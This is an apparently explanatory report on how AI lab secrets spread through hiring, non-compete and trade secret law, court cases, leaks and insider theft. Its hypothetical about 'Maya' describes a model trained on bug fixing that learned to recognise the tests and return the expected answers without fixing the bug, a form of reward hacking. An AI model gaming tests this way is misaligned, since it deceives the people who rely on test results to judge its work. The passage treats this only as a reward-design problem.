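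Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced patents that cited at least one other American company twice as much as it reduced patents that cited only the applicant's own work or that of universities, governments and foreigners. This is the most relevant result for secret AI leads, because it concerns companies' use of each other's knowledge. We would expect this pattern if people carry knowledge between companies and non-competes keep that knowledge where it is.

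These percentages are a poor guide to how much faster a secret spreads in California than in a strict state such as Florida. The average legal change was about a tenth of the scale, the gap between those two states is much larger, and the effect may not grow in proportion to the gap.

### The case for letting employers enforce them

Edmund Kitch gave the classic defence of non-competes in 1980. A company pays for research because it expects a return, and it has less reason to pay if its staff can take the results to a competitor. The same applies to training. A related argument is that non-competes let colleagues share what they know more freely. A company that worries its engineers will soon join a rival may show each of them only part of a project, which slows its own work.

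The evidence supports the first half of this argument. Two studies found that companies invested more when non-compete enforcement became stricter, though they disagree about the kind of investment. Johnson and colleagues found that listed companies invested more in intangibles, such as research, while their physical investment didn't change. Jessica Jeffers (2023) found more physical investment and no change in the intangible kind. But the companies that Johnson and colleagues studied produced fewer patents despite the extra spending. They lost more from no longer being able to hire people who had learned things elsewhere than they gained from the additional research.

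The effect on new companies is also disputed. Johnson and colleagues found fewer new companies after enforcement of non-competes became stricter, but Reinmuth and Rockall found no significant change in applications to start a business. This matters because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. If non-competes mainly slow moves between existing companies, they would do less to prevent another Anthropic than Gilson's argument suggests.

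The claim about internal sharing is much less well tested, because patent counts don't show what colleagues tell one another. Some research suggests that non-competes affect the kind of work companies do as well as the amount. Annamaria Conti (2014) estimated from changes of law in Texas and Florida that companies take on riskier research when non-competes are easier to enforce. A 2022 study of medical devices found that stricter enforcement encouraged inventions that built on existing knowledge and discouraged those that departed from it.

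Economic models can explain why companies might want more secrecy than is good for their industry. In Krishna Dasaratha's model (2023), companies can guard their ideas or be open and learn from others. A company that opens up also helps other companies, but it ignores that benefit when choosing because it gets nothing for it, so there is too much secrecy and too little innovation. Liyan Shi (2023) built a model that also counts the investment that non-competes encourage, and fitted it to American executives' contracts. Executives under non-competes moved less and their companies invested more, as Kitch would have predicted, but Shi still concluded that the best policy was close to a ban. In her model, employers use the clauses largely to extract payment from whoever hires the executive next.

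In both models, the spread of knowledge is a benefit, and someone who fears that spread would want to weigh it differently. Neither model covers a company trying to keep a dangerous capability from others.

### The law where other AI researchers work

The United States nearly adopted a national rule like California's. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a ban on almost all non-competes. A federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The FTC appealed but, under a new chair, withdrew the appeal in September 2025. It now challenges non-competes case by case, though National Law Review's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (2026) lists little beyond one action against a pet cremation company and some warning letters. A bill in Congress to ban most non-competes has not advanced since June 2025.

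The law therefore still varies by state. North Dakota, Oklahoma and Minnesota have near-total bans, and Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, has recently enacted one. In 2018 Massachusetts, whose Route 128 technology corridor fell behind Silicon Valley, limited non-competes to a year and required employers to offer pay or some other agreed benefit in return.

Many of the other new state laws protect only people who earn less than a set amount, and AI researchers earn far more than that. Colorado, for example, allows non-competes for highly paid workers when an employer needs the clauses to protect trade secrets, according to Mayer Brown's *Recent Developments In US Noncompete Law* (2026). Frontier researchers fit that exception almost exactly. Florida's CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, goes further and permits non-competes of up to four years for people who earn more than twice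 the average wage in their county, according to Mondaq's *States Continue To Restrict Non-Compete Agreements*. If a researcher bound by such a clause moved to San Francisco, Florida and California law would conflict, and the outcome might depend on which state's court ruled first.

Britain matters more than most American states because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. No statute limits its length or requires the employer to pay during it, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*, and senior managers commonly have clauses of six to twelve months. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that DeepMind held some British staff to non-competes of six months and some senior researchers to a year,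 and paid them during that time. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

A wait of that length can use up part of a secret's value. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continues, the requirement falls by about 40% during a six-month wait (1 − 2^(−6/8) ≈ 0.41), so the new employer may already have matched the methods the researcher brings. Knowledge of which approaches fail probably stays useful for longer. A wait also only delays the move. Zeki Data's count shows that many people do leave DeepMind for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, though it doesn't separate the London staff from the rest.

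Start-ups in London have objected to these waits. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Inherent Labs, which former DeepMind staff founded, published an open letter in September 2026, signed by 20 founders, against non-competes, long notice periods and enforced leave. On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, pledged legislation so that non-competes would no longer stop promising start-ups from hiring.

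He didn't say what the legislation would do. In the Budget on 28 October, the government said that the reform would cover the whole economy and that it would set out a detailed position in early 2027. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) points out that the government did not choose between a ban, a cap on length and a salary threshold. A salary threshold would leave most DeepMind researchers subject to non-competes, as they are now. The law may also not change at all. British governments have examined non-competes repeatedly since 2016, and one announced a three-month cap in 2023, but Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) notes that none of these efforts produced a law.

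China's national Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, allows non-competes only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. They may last at most two years, and the employer must pay monthly compensation throughout. A Chinese laboratory willing to pay can legally keep a leading researcher away from domestic rivals for longer than the reported periods at DeepMind. Enforcing the clause against someone who has moved to California would be much harder.

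### What employers use instead

The closest substitute for a non-compete is a long period of paid notice, which British employers call garden leave. If the contract requires six months' notice, for example, the company pays the employee's full salary for six months after they resign, but cuts off access to its systems and tells them to stay at home. Because they are still an employee, they can't work for a rival. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that British companies will use garden leave more if the government bans non-competes. Some employers had already lengthened their notice periods after the 2023 proposal. *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) suggests that the government might respond by capping notice periods as well.

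Garden leave is less useful in California. Most employees there can resign whenever they like, and a court might well find that section 16600 voids a contract that keeps them from starting a job elsewhere for six months.

Californian companies mainly use money to keep employees. They grant shares that vest over several years, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages. A researcher who receives $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, for example, gives up $6 million by leaving after one year. If the company's value triples in that first year, the unvested shares are worth $18 million, so this works best at the fastest-growing companies. Companies also offer retention bonuses, which employees receive only if they stay until a certain date.

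These payments make hiring someone more expensive but don't prevent it. A wealthy rival can offer to replace whatever the researcher would lose, as Meta could with packages worth more than $100 million, but a start-up or a university usually can't. Unvested shares may therefore do more to keep knowledge from small newcomers than to stop it from circulating among the few richest laboratories, where most of it already goes.

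California has also begun to restrict employers' use of debt to keep workers from leaving. Since 1 January 2026, AB 692 has barred new employment contracts from requiring workers to pay their employer if they leave. According to Mayer Brown, the law exempts some signing bonuses if the employer gives proper notice and reduces the sum owed over time. The law probably doesn't cover unvested shares, because an employee who forfeits them pays nothing back. Companies therefore have a reason to pay people later instead of paying them early and reclaiming the money.

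Employers can also agree not to recruit each other's staff. Such a no-poach agreement needs no clause in anyone's contract, and the employees may never learn of it. In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees, that is, not to approach people who hadn't applied for a job. Cold calls matter because they reach people who are content in their jobs, and those may be the people who know most about a project that is going well.

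The six companies settled at once and promised to stop. About 64,000 employees brought a separate lawsuit, which Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled in 2015 for $415 million. Since 2016 the Justice Department has said that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes. The department did allow hiring restrictions that a genuine joint project requires, but it alleged in its 2010 complaint that these agreements went well beyond any such need. Google's planned investment in Jeff Dean's new company might therefore lawfully include some limit on recruiting from each other, if the two companies could show that their joint work depended on it.

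## What trade secret law forbids a departing researcher to take

Since employers in California can't enforce non-competes, they rely on trade secret law to limit what a researcher takes to a rival. They can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which Congress passed in 2016, under California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, or under both. Mondaq reports that the legal data company Lex Machina counted 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the DTSA took effect.

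### What the former employer has to prove

Under the DTSA, the employer must first show that it has a trade secret. The information must be valuable because it is secret, and others must not be able to work it out readily by proper means. The employer must also have taken reasonable steps to protect it, such as using passwords, access limits and confidentiality agreements. Finally, the secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show for a commercial AI model.

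The employer must then show misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful, so two laboratories that separately find the same training recipe may both use it.

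California's statute defines misappropriation in almost the same words as the DTSA, but it requires the defendant to prove that a competitor could easily have worked the information out, whereas the DTSA requires the employer to prove that a competitor couldn't. National Law Review's *$40 Million Trade Secrets Award Vacated Due To Trial Court Error* describes how Comet Technologies lost an award because of this difference. A jury had awarded Comet $40 million, half of it as punishment, after three senior engineers left for a competitor, XP Power, allegedly taking thousands of confidential files. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California, ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the information was easy to work out. An AI laboratory suing under the DTSA would have to show that a competent rival couldn't readily have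 put its method together from the many published papers.

An employer that wins a trade secret suit can obtain damages and an injunction, a court order that forbids further use of the secret. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for theft, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a secret to the government to report a suspected crime.

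### A secret or a worker's own skill

Neither statute precisely defines the difference between a trade secret and a worker's general skill. Courts decide case by case, considering how specific the information is to one employer and whether other trained people in the field know it. A researcher who has learned to diagnose unstable training runs can use that skill anywhere, but the exact settings that stabilised one company's largest run are much more likely to be a secret.

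A researcher who memorises those settings instead of downloading them still isn't free to use them, because the federal definition of a trade secret covers information whether or not anyone has stored it. But California courts are wary of claims over what people remember. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), Apple won against a start-up that sued it for hiring some of the start-up's engineers. The appeal court reasoned that letting a company sue a former employee for using "his or her own knowledge" would impose a non-compete after the fact. Apple is now suing OpenAI over former Apple employees, and Mondaq calls the *Hooked* precedent OpenAI's strongest response.

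Employers can try to avoid the problem with a confidentiality agreement that covers everything an employee learns at work. California courts limit such agreements too. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a former quantitative trader from working in his field. His knowledge, like an AI researcher's, consisted largely of mathematical methods and a sense of which ones worked.

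### Why California rejects inevitable disclosure

Some American courts go further and stop a person from taking a job because the new work would inevitably draw on a former employer's secrets. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior manager who knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans, accepted a job at Quaker, which sold competing drinks. A federal appeal court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the job for several months, without requiring PepsiCo to show that he had taken documents. It agreed that he could hardly make decisions at Quaker without relying on what he knew. The judges also gave weight to his lack of candour with PepsiCo about his plans.

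This doctrine of inevitable disclosure suits methods that a researcher remembers. A researcher who knows that one approach failed at a former laboratory can't ignore that when choosing the next experiment. A court that applied the doctrine could bar the researcher from similar work until the knowledge had lost its value, and the former employer wouldn't have to find out what the researcher had told new colleagues.

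A California appeal court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, had handled its business with Home Depot and then moved to a competitor, Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. The court accepted that some of what he knew could be secret, but it refused to infer that he would misuse it just because he knew it and had taken a similar job. It said the doctrine would give Schlage a non-compete that Whyte had never agreed to and that California would not have enforced anyway.

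The DTSA similarly forbids a judge from using it to bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. A Californian employer can still get an order before any secret reaches a rival, but it needs evidence such as copied files or a message announcing a plan to use them.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

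Elon Musk's company xAI said it had that kind of evidence when it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused Li of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a California computer access law, and committing fraud. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claims that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares and that, when confronted, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide it.

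At a hearing on 2 September, five days after xAI sued, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, a commentary by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats the order as a finding that xAI was likely to win on its trade secret claim, though such a finding is provisional.

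The FBI was also investigating Li. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, pointed out that anything he said in the civil case could help prosecutors, but if he stayed silent, xAI could ask the court to count his silence against him. When asked whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI, Li invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination. The court has so far issued provisional orders, and no verdict has been reported. OpenAI says Li never worked there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*.

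### Why xAI's suit against OpenAI failed

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited eight xAI employees and encouraged them to bring confidential information. Two of them, Li and another engineer, Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to personal devices after meeting OpenAI's recruiters.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim, not whether they are true. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that allegations "about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were notably absent. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told anyone to take the code or that the recruits used it after joining. Lin added that xAI might have had claims against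 a couple of the employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

xAI's lawyers replied that evidence of encouragement would be in OpenAI's files, which they could see only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from other litigation. Lin refused in March because, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, she thought xAI should have investigated before it sued. This is a serious obstacle for any laboratory that suspects a rival, since the rival usually holds the proof.

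The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li had worked on reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 model. In this kind of training, a model receives a score for each attempt at a task. xAI claimed that his slides covered its training recipes, its most effective methods and the problems it had found. xAI argued that OpenAI must have known it was asking for secrets, because it normally asks candidates to present a past project.

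Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she called questions about past work a routine part of hiring. She reasoned that if such questions were enough to show that a company had encouraged theft, almost any employer that interviews candidates could face a lawsuit.

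xAI also hadn't shown that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. It pointed to the words "confidential material" on the first slide. But it didn't give the court the slides or even allege that Li had displayed them. He might have used them as notes, and "confidential" might have referred to his promise to keep OpenAI's recruitment process private. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company allegedly received a report that bore its competitor's name and the words "Internal Only", along with an instruction not to show it to others.

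Lin then held that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI's staff had known. xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received what Li told it, and Lin ruled that a company acquires a secret under the DTSA only if it does something to obtain it. She relied partly on *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), in which a California court interpreted the same words in the state's statute and decided that inadvertently coming into possession of a secret does not count as acquiring it. She reasoned that otherwise a company might be liable merely for possessing a secret.

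A laboratory can therefore ask candidates open questions about their work and listen to the answers at little legal risk, at least under Lin's reading. Candidates have much less protection, because disclosing a secret may break both the law and a contract. The laboratory also faces more risk if it uses what it heard, because use is a separate form of misappropriation. A company that knowingly builds a candidate's secret recipe into its next model could be liable even if it never asked for the recipe. xAI's claim failed on this point because xAI had no facts about what OpenAI did afterwards.

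On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Hours later OpenAI asked for its legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The request was for $1,041,859.90, which OpenAI described as a conservative part of what it had spent. A defendant can recover fees if the plaintiff sued in bad faith, and under the test OpenAI relied on, it had to show both that the claim was "objectively specious", meaning plainly without substance, and that xAI had an improper motive. OpenAI argued that xAI sued to discourage people from joining its rival. xAI answered that it had evidence of employees taking its information. The judge refused the request on 30 September, as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports, because xAI's claims had fallen short without being objectively specious. (By then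 xAI was called SpaceXAI.)

If OpenAI had won its fees, laboratories would have had more reason to hesitate before suing over suspicious departures. Other district judges don't have to follow the ruling on passive receipt, and the Ninth Circuit could reject it on appeal.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026, less than a month after Lin's final ruling. The employees are Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026. According to Mondaq, Apple alleged the kind of active conduct that xAI could not.

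According to Apple, Liu kept a company laptop, used a flaw in Apple's login system to enter its network after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. Tan allegedly used internal codenames to ask candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring "actual parts", design files and prototypes to interviews. Apple says he and colleagues also gave recruits an internal document about its checks on departing staff. If that is true, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it didn't know the material was confidential. Apple also alleges that OpenAI got a supplier to use Apple's secret metal-finishing technique by pretending to have Apple's permission.

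In August Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. On 30 November it asked to update its complaint to cover at least 481 alleged trade secrets, according to Mekelburg in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. In the new filing, Apple accuses Tan of moving tens of thousands of files to a personal computer and hiding the confidentiality markings on documents. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says it has no need for Apple's secrets. In August it said Tan had told employees not to use other companies' confidential information.

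OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. Just before a hearing on 14 October, it told the court that an employee who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. OpenAI says this person also presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence for the claim. On 27 November OpenAI filed counterclaims, described in Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*. One argument is that Apple's employment agreements treat nearly everything non-public that an engineer learns there as Apple's property, and so restrict the engineer's use of professional skills. The dispute in *Brown v. TGS Management* was much the same.

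The court has so far ruled only on preliminary matters. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides, scripts and candidates' technical presentations, as Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports. He refused Apple early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, though he left room for a narrower request. Of the experts who examined Liu's computer, Apple's concluded that in March 2026 he had used a file containing Apple secrets, while OpenAI's said there was no proof of the use Apple alleges.

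At the hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple has since described this agreement as an order to stop using its information, but OpenAI entered into it voluntarily, although Davila can enforce it. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, and *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) notes that neither company has proved its allegations of theft.

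### From hardware to algorithms

The same statute covers a stolen circuit board and a stolen training recipe, and some of Apple's methods would work for an AI laboratory. Copying code leaves the same traces as copying a design file. An interviewer's question about an unreleased model by its internal codename could help show that the interviewer's company was looking for secrets. A laboratory whose complaint survived dismissal could also ask for interview scripts, as Apple did.

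But much of Apple's evidence has no equivalent for algorithms. Somebody who brings a prototype to an interview has plainly taken something, whereas a researcher can describe a valuable method in two sentences without carrying anything. Apple can also buy OpenAI's device and examine its metal finish, but xAI couldn't learn how OpenAI rewarded a model during training by using the finished model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that proving use might have been xAI's hardest task if the case had continued, because xAI would have had to show that a particular file or method shaped something inside OpenAI's models.

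A promise not to use disputed secrets is also harder to keep. OpenAI can lock away a drawing, but it can't stop an engineer who is choosing between two experiments from remembering that one has already failed elsewhere.

### A reward design that failed and one that worked

Suppose Maya works at Laboratory A, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to fix software bugs. The reward design is the rule for scoring each attempt. A's first design gave points for every test the program passed, and the model learned to write code that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers without fixing the bug. A's second design, which worked, used hidden tests and subtracted points when the model altered test files, with a penalty that started small and grew on a particular schedule. Maya then joins Laboratory B in San Francisco and takes no files.

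B can hire her and have her work on reward design straight away. Under *Whyte*, A can't stop this by arguing that she will inevitably use what she knows. Whether she may use a piece of that knowledge in the job depends on how specific it is.

| What Maya does | Likely legal position | Evidence A might find |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that models learn to cheat on tests | Free to say, because published research describes the problem | None needed |
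| Designs and tests a new reward using her experience | Her own skill | B's records of how it reached the design |
| Says that A's first design failed | Uncertain: the result could be a secret | Perhaps only a colleague's memory |
| Rebuilds A's penalty schedule from memory | Probably misappropriation, if the schedule is secret | B's code and messages |
| Brings A's experiment logs | Misappropriation and breach of contract | Download records |

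The third row is uncertain because a failure can be a trade secret. The lawyers who drafted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, gave the example of costly research proving that a process won't work. But A's failure may not be secret enough, since other researchers have published examples of models cheating on tests. A strict rule would also be hard to follow, because Maya could give the result away just by arguing against a colleague's plan.

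To sue Maya over the penalty schedule, A would have to show that it kept the schedule secret, that a rival couldn't readily have worked it out, and that she disclosed or used it. To sue B as well, A would need facts showing that B knew or should have known that the schedule was A's secret. A question from B's manager such as "What penalty did A use?" would be good evidence. If the manager had asked only how she would approach the problem, A would be close to xAI's position.

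If B's model stopped cheating on tests two months after Maya arrived, A might notice. B could reply that its own researchers had tried several penalties, and dated experiment records would support that claim. The best evidence that B had used Maya's knowledge of the failed design would be that B never ran a particular experiment, but laboratories skip experiments for many reasons.

The amounts at stake may also be too small to justify a suit. Suppose B has six candidate designs, only one of which works, and tests them in random order at $400,000 and two weeks each. If Maya rules out one failure, the average number of tests falls from 3.5 to three, which saves $200,000 and a week. If she names the design that works, B needs only one test and saves an average of $1 million and five weeks. OpenAI's partial bill for defeating xAI's complaint was slightly more than $1 million, and that case never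 reached trial.

A might care more about losing the five weeks than about the money, but a court is unlikely to act in time to restore them. Lin took almost nine months to dispose of xAI's suit, and Apple will wait about a year for its trial. xAI got its order against Li in days, but it had evidence of copied files, which A wouldn't have against Maya.

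## Leaks and theft by insiders

Secrets also get out when an employee talks to a reporter, someone posts a company's files online, or an insider copies or records material for a private purpose. What a rival can then build depends on what was leaked or taken.

### News that a model exists

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery involving a project called Q*. One source said Q* could solve maths problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received one. After returning to his job, Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that at least the project was real.

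In a second report, in July 2024, Reuters said that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and aimed to use it to make models better at reasoning. A source compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that Stanford researchers had published in 2022. In that method, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. OpenAI released o1 two months after the report.

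Rivals could therefore read about this work for nearly all of the ten months that, by Buck's count, OpenAI kept o1 secret. They could have built almost nothing from the first report, which left unclear whether the advance came from the training, the architecture or a way of searching through possible answers, so outsiders had to guess from the name. The second report was more useful because it pointed to a published method that any laboratory could try the same week, but it didn't reveal what OpenAI had changed to make the method work on a large model.

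No other company released a comparable reasoning model before o1, but several did in the months after, when they could use o1 and read OpenAI's own account of it. That suggests the leaks alone weren't enough for competitors to build one. But the leaks may have led some of those companies to start work sooner, and so to release their models earlier than they otherwise would have.

A company can also leak its own news by accident. In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left draft announcements in publicly accessible files. One draft described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, as more capable than any the company had released. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and announced it about two weeks later. The draft covered the model's capabilities and risks, especially in cybersecurity, but a rival could not have used it to train a model.

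### Technical details of GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. That June, the engineer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models, each with 220 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. In July, SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account, which described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters. In this design, only some parts of the model process each token, or fragment of text, which makes a very large model cheaper to train and run. OpenAI confirmed neither account, and the two disagree about the number of experts.

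If SemiAnalysis was right, a rival could work out roughly what GPT-4 had cost to train. The usual approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

SemiAnalysis reported that the model used about 280 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It estimated that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about three months, at a cost of about $63 million.

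A company planning its own large model could use those numbers to decide how many chips to order and how much text to collect. It also learned that OpenAI had probably used a mixture of experts at this scale. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had published a version of that design in 2017, but laboratories had reason to doubt that it would train reliably in a model this big, and the reports could reduce that doubt. The reports didn't explain how to clean the data or recover a training run that became unstable, so a rival still had to solve those problems itself or hire someone who had.

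### Weights and code that anyone could download

The LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023 through researchers who had applied to Meta for copies. Someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta had already published a paper on the model's design and training data, so the leak gave outsiders the one part that most of them couldn't afford to produce themselves.

Researchers at Stanford soon showed how cheaply someone with the weights could adapt them. For less than $600, they had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them to make Alpaca. OpenAI and Google gained little from the leak because they already had stronger models. The main beneficiaries were hobbyists, universities and small companies, which could now build their own assistants. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor for the public, including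 most businesses, to download.

The French developer Mistral lost a model in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and people who tried it found it surprisingly good. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had built by training Meta's Llama 2 further. Mistral no longer considered this model its best. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely to save memory. This lowers quality somewhat and makes further training awkward, but users converted the copy to a more convenient format and combined it with other models.

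According to press reports at the end of March 2026, Anthropic published a version of its coding tool, Claude Code, with an extra file from which readers could reconstruct about half a million lines of the tool's source code. Anthropic blamed a packaging error. Claude Code is the program around the model that decides which files the model sees, which commands it may run and what happens when a command fails. A competitor could study those choices and improve its own tool within weeks. Readers also found signs of features that Anthropic hadn't announced. But the package didn't include the weights of the Claude model or the code used to train it. A competitor that copied the program would have needed a model as good as Claude to get the same results, and Anthropic could still have sued it for copying.

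### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding took documents about computing infrastructure. Google hired him in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI work efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid Google's monitoring.

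Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He had not told Google about either company. Zhisuan wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

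In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had made some new uploads from China. While he was there, a colleague had scanned his badge at the office to make him appear present. Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned on 29 December that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. By then he had already resigned, and more than 19 months had passed since the first upload.

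The indictment sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three cover Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the software that manages them. Two cover its GPU machines and their software, and two cover a custom network card that moves data between machines. None covers a model's weights or a training recipe. Accounts differ on how much was taken. The indictment alleged more than 1,000 files, Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500, and the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* counts more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets.

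A rival would have found the GPU documents much easier to use than the TPU documents. Copying a TPU takes a team of chip designers and a factory able to make advanced chips. A company can buy GPUs, however, and Zhisuan proposed to develop software that keeps thousands of them working together. Good software of this kind raises the computing power that a developer gets from its chips, whatever model it trains on them. Ding also understood much of what was in the files from his own job, so it's hard to separate what they would have added from what he could have rebuilt without them.

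There is no public evidence that anyone built anything with the documents. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material and that nobody had shown any commercial use of it, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026). Before the trial, Ding had argued that he never managed to disclose the secrets, as Courthouse News reported. Neither argument prevented his conviction, because the law punishes taking a secret for someone else's economic benefit even if the plan fails. His lawyers told the court that Zhisuan is now defunct.

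### What the courts decided about Ding

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret. To prove theft, prosecutors had to show that he meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that Google would suffer. Economic espionage required proof that he intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body it controls, would benefit. The FBI called the verdict the first conviction on charges of AI-related economic espionage.

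On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind when he copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors had relied heavily on what Ding did later. In late 2023, for example, he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power.

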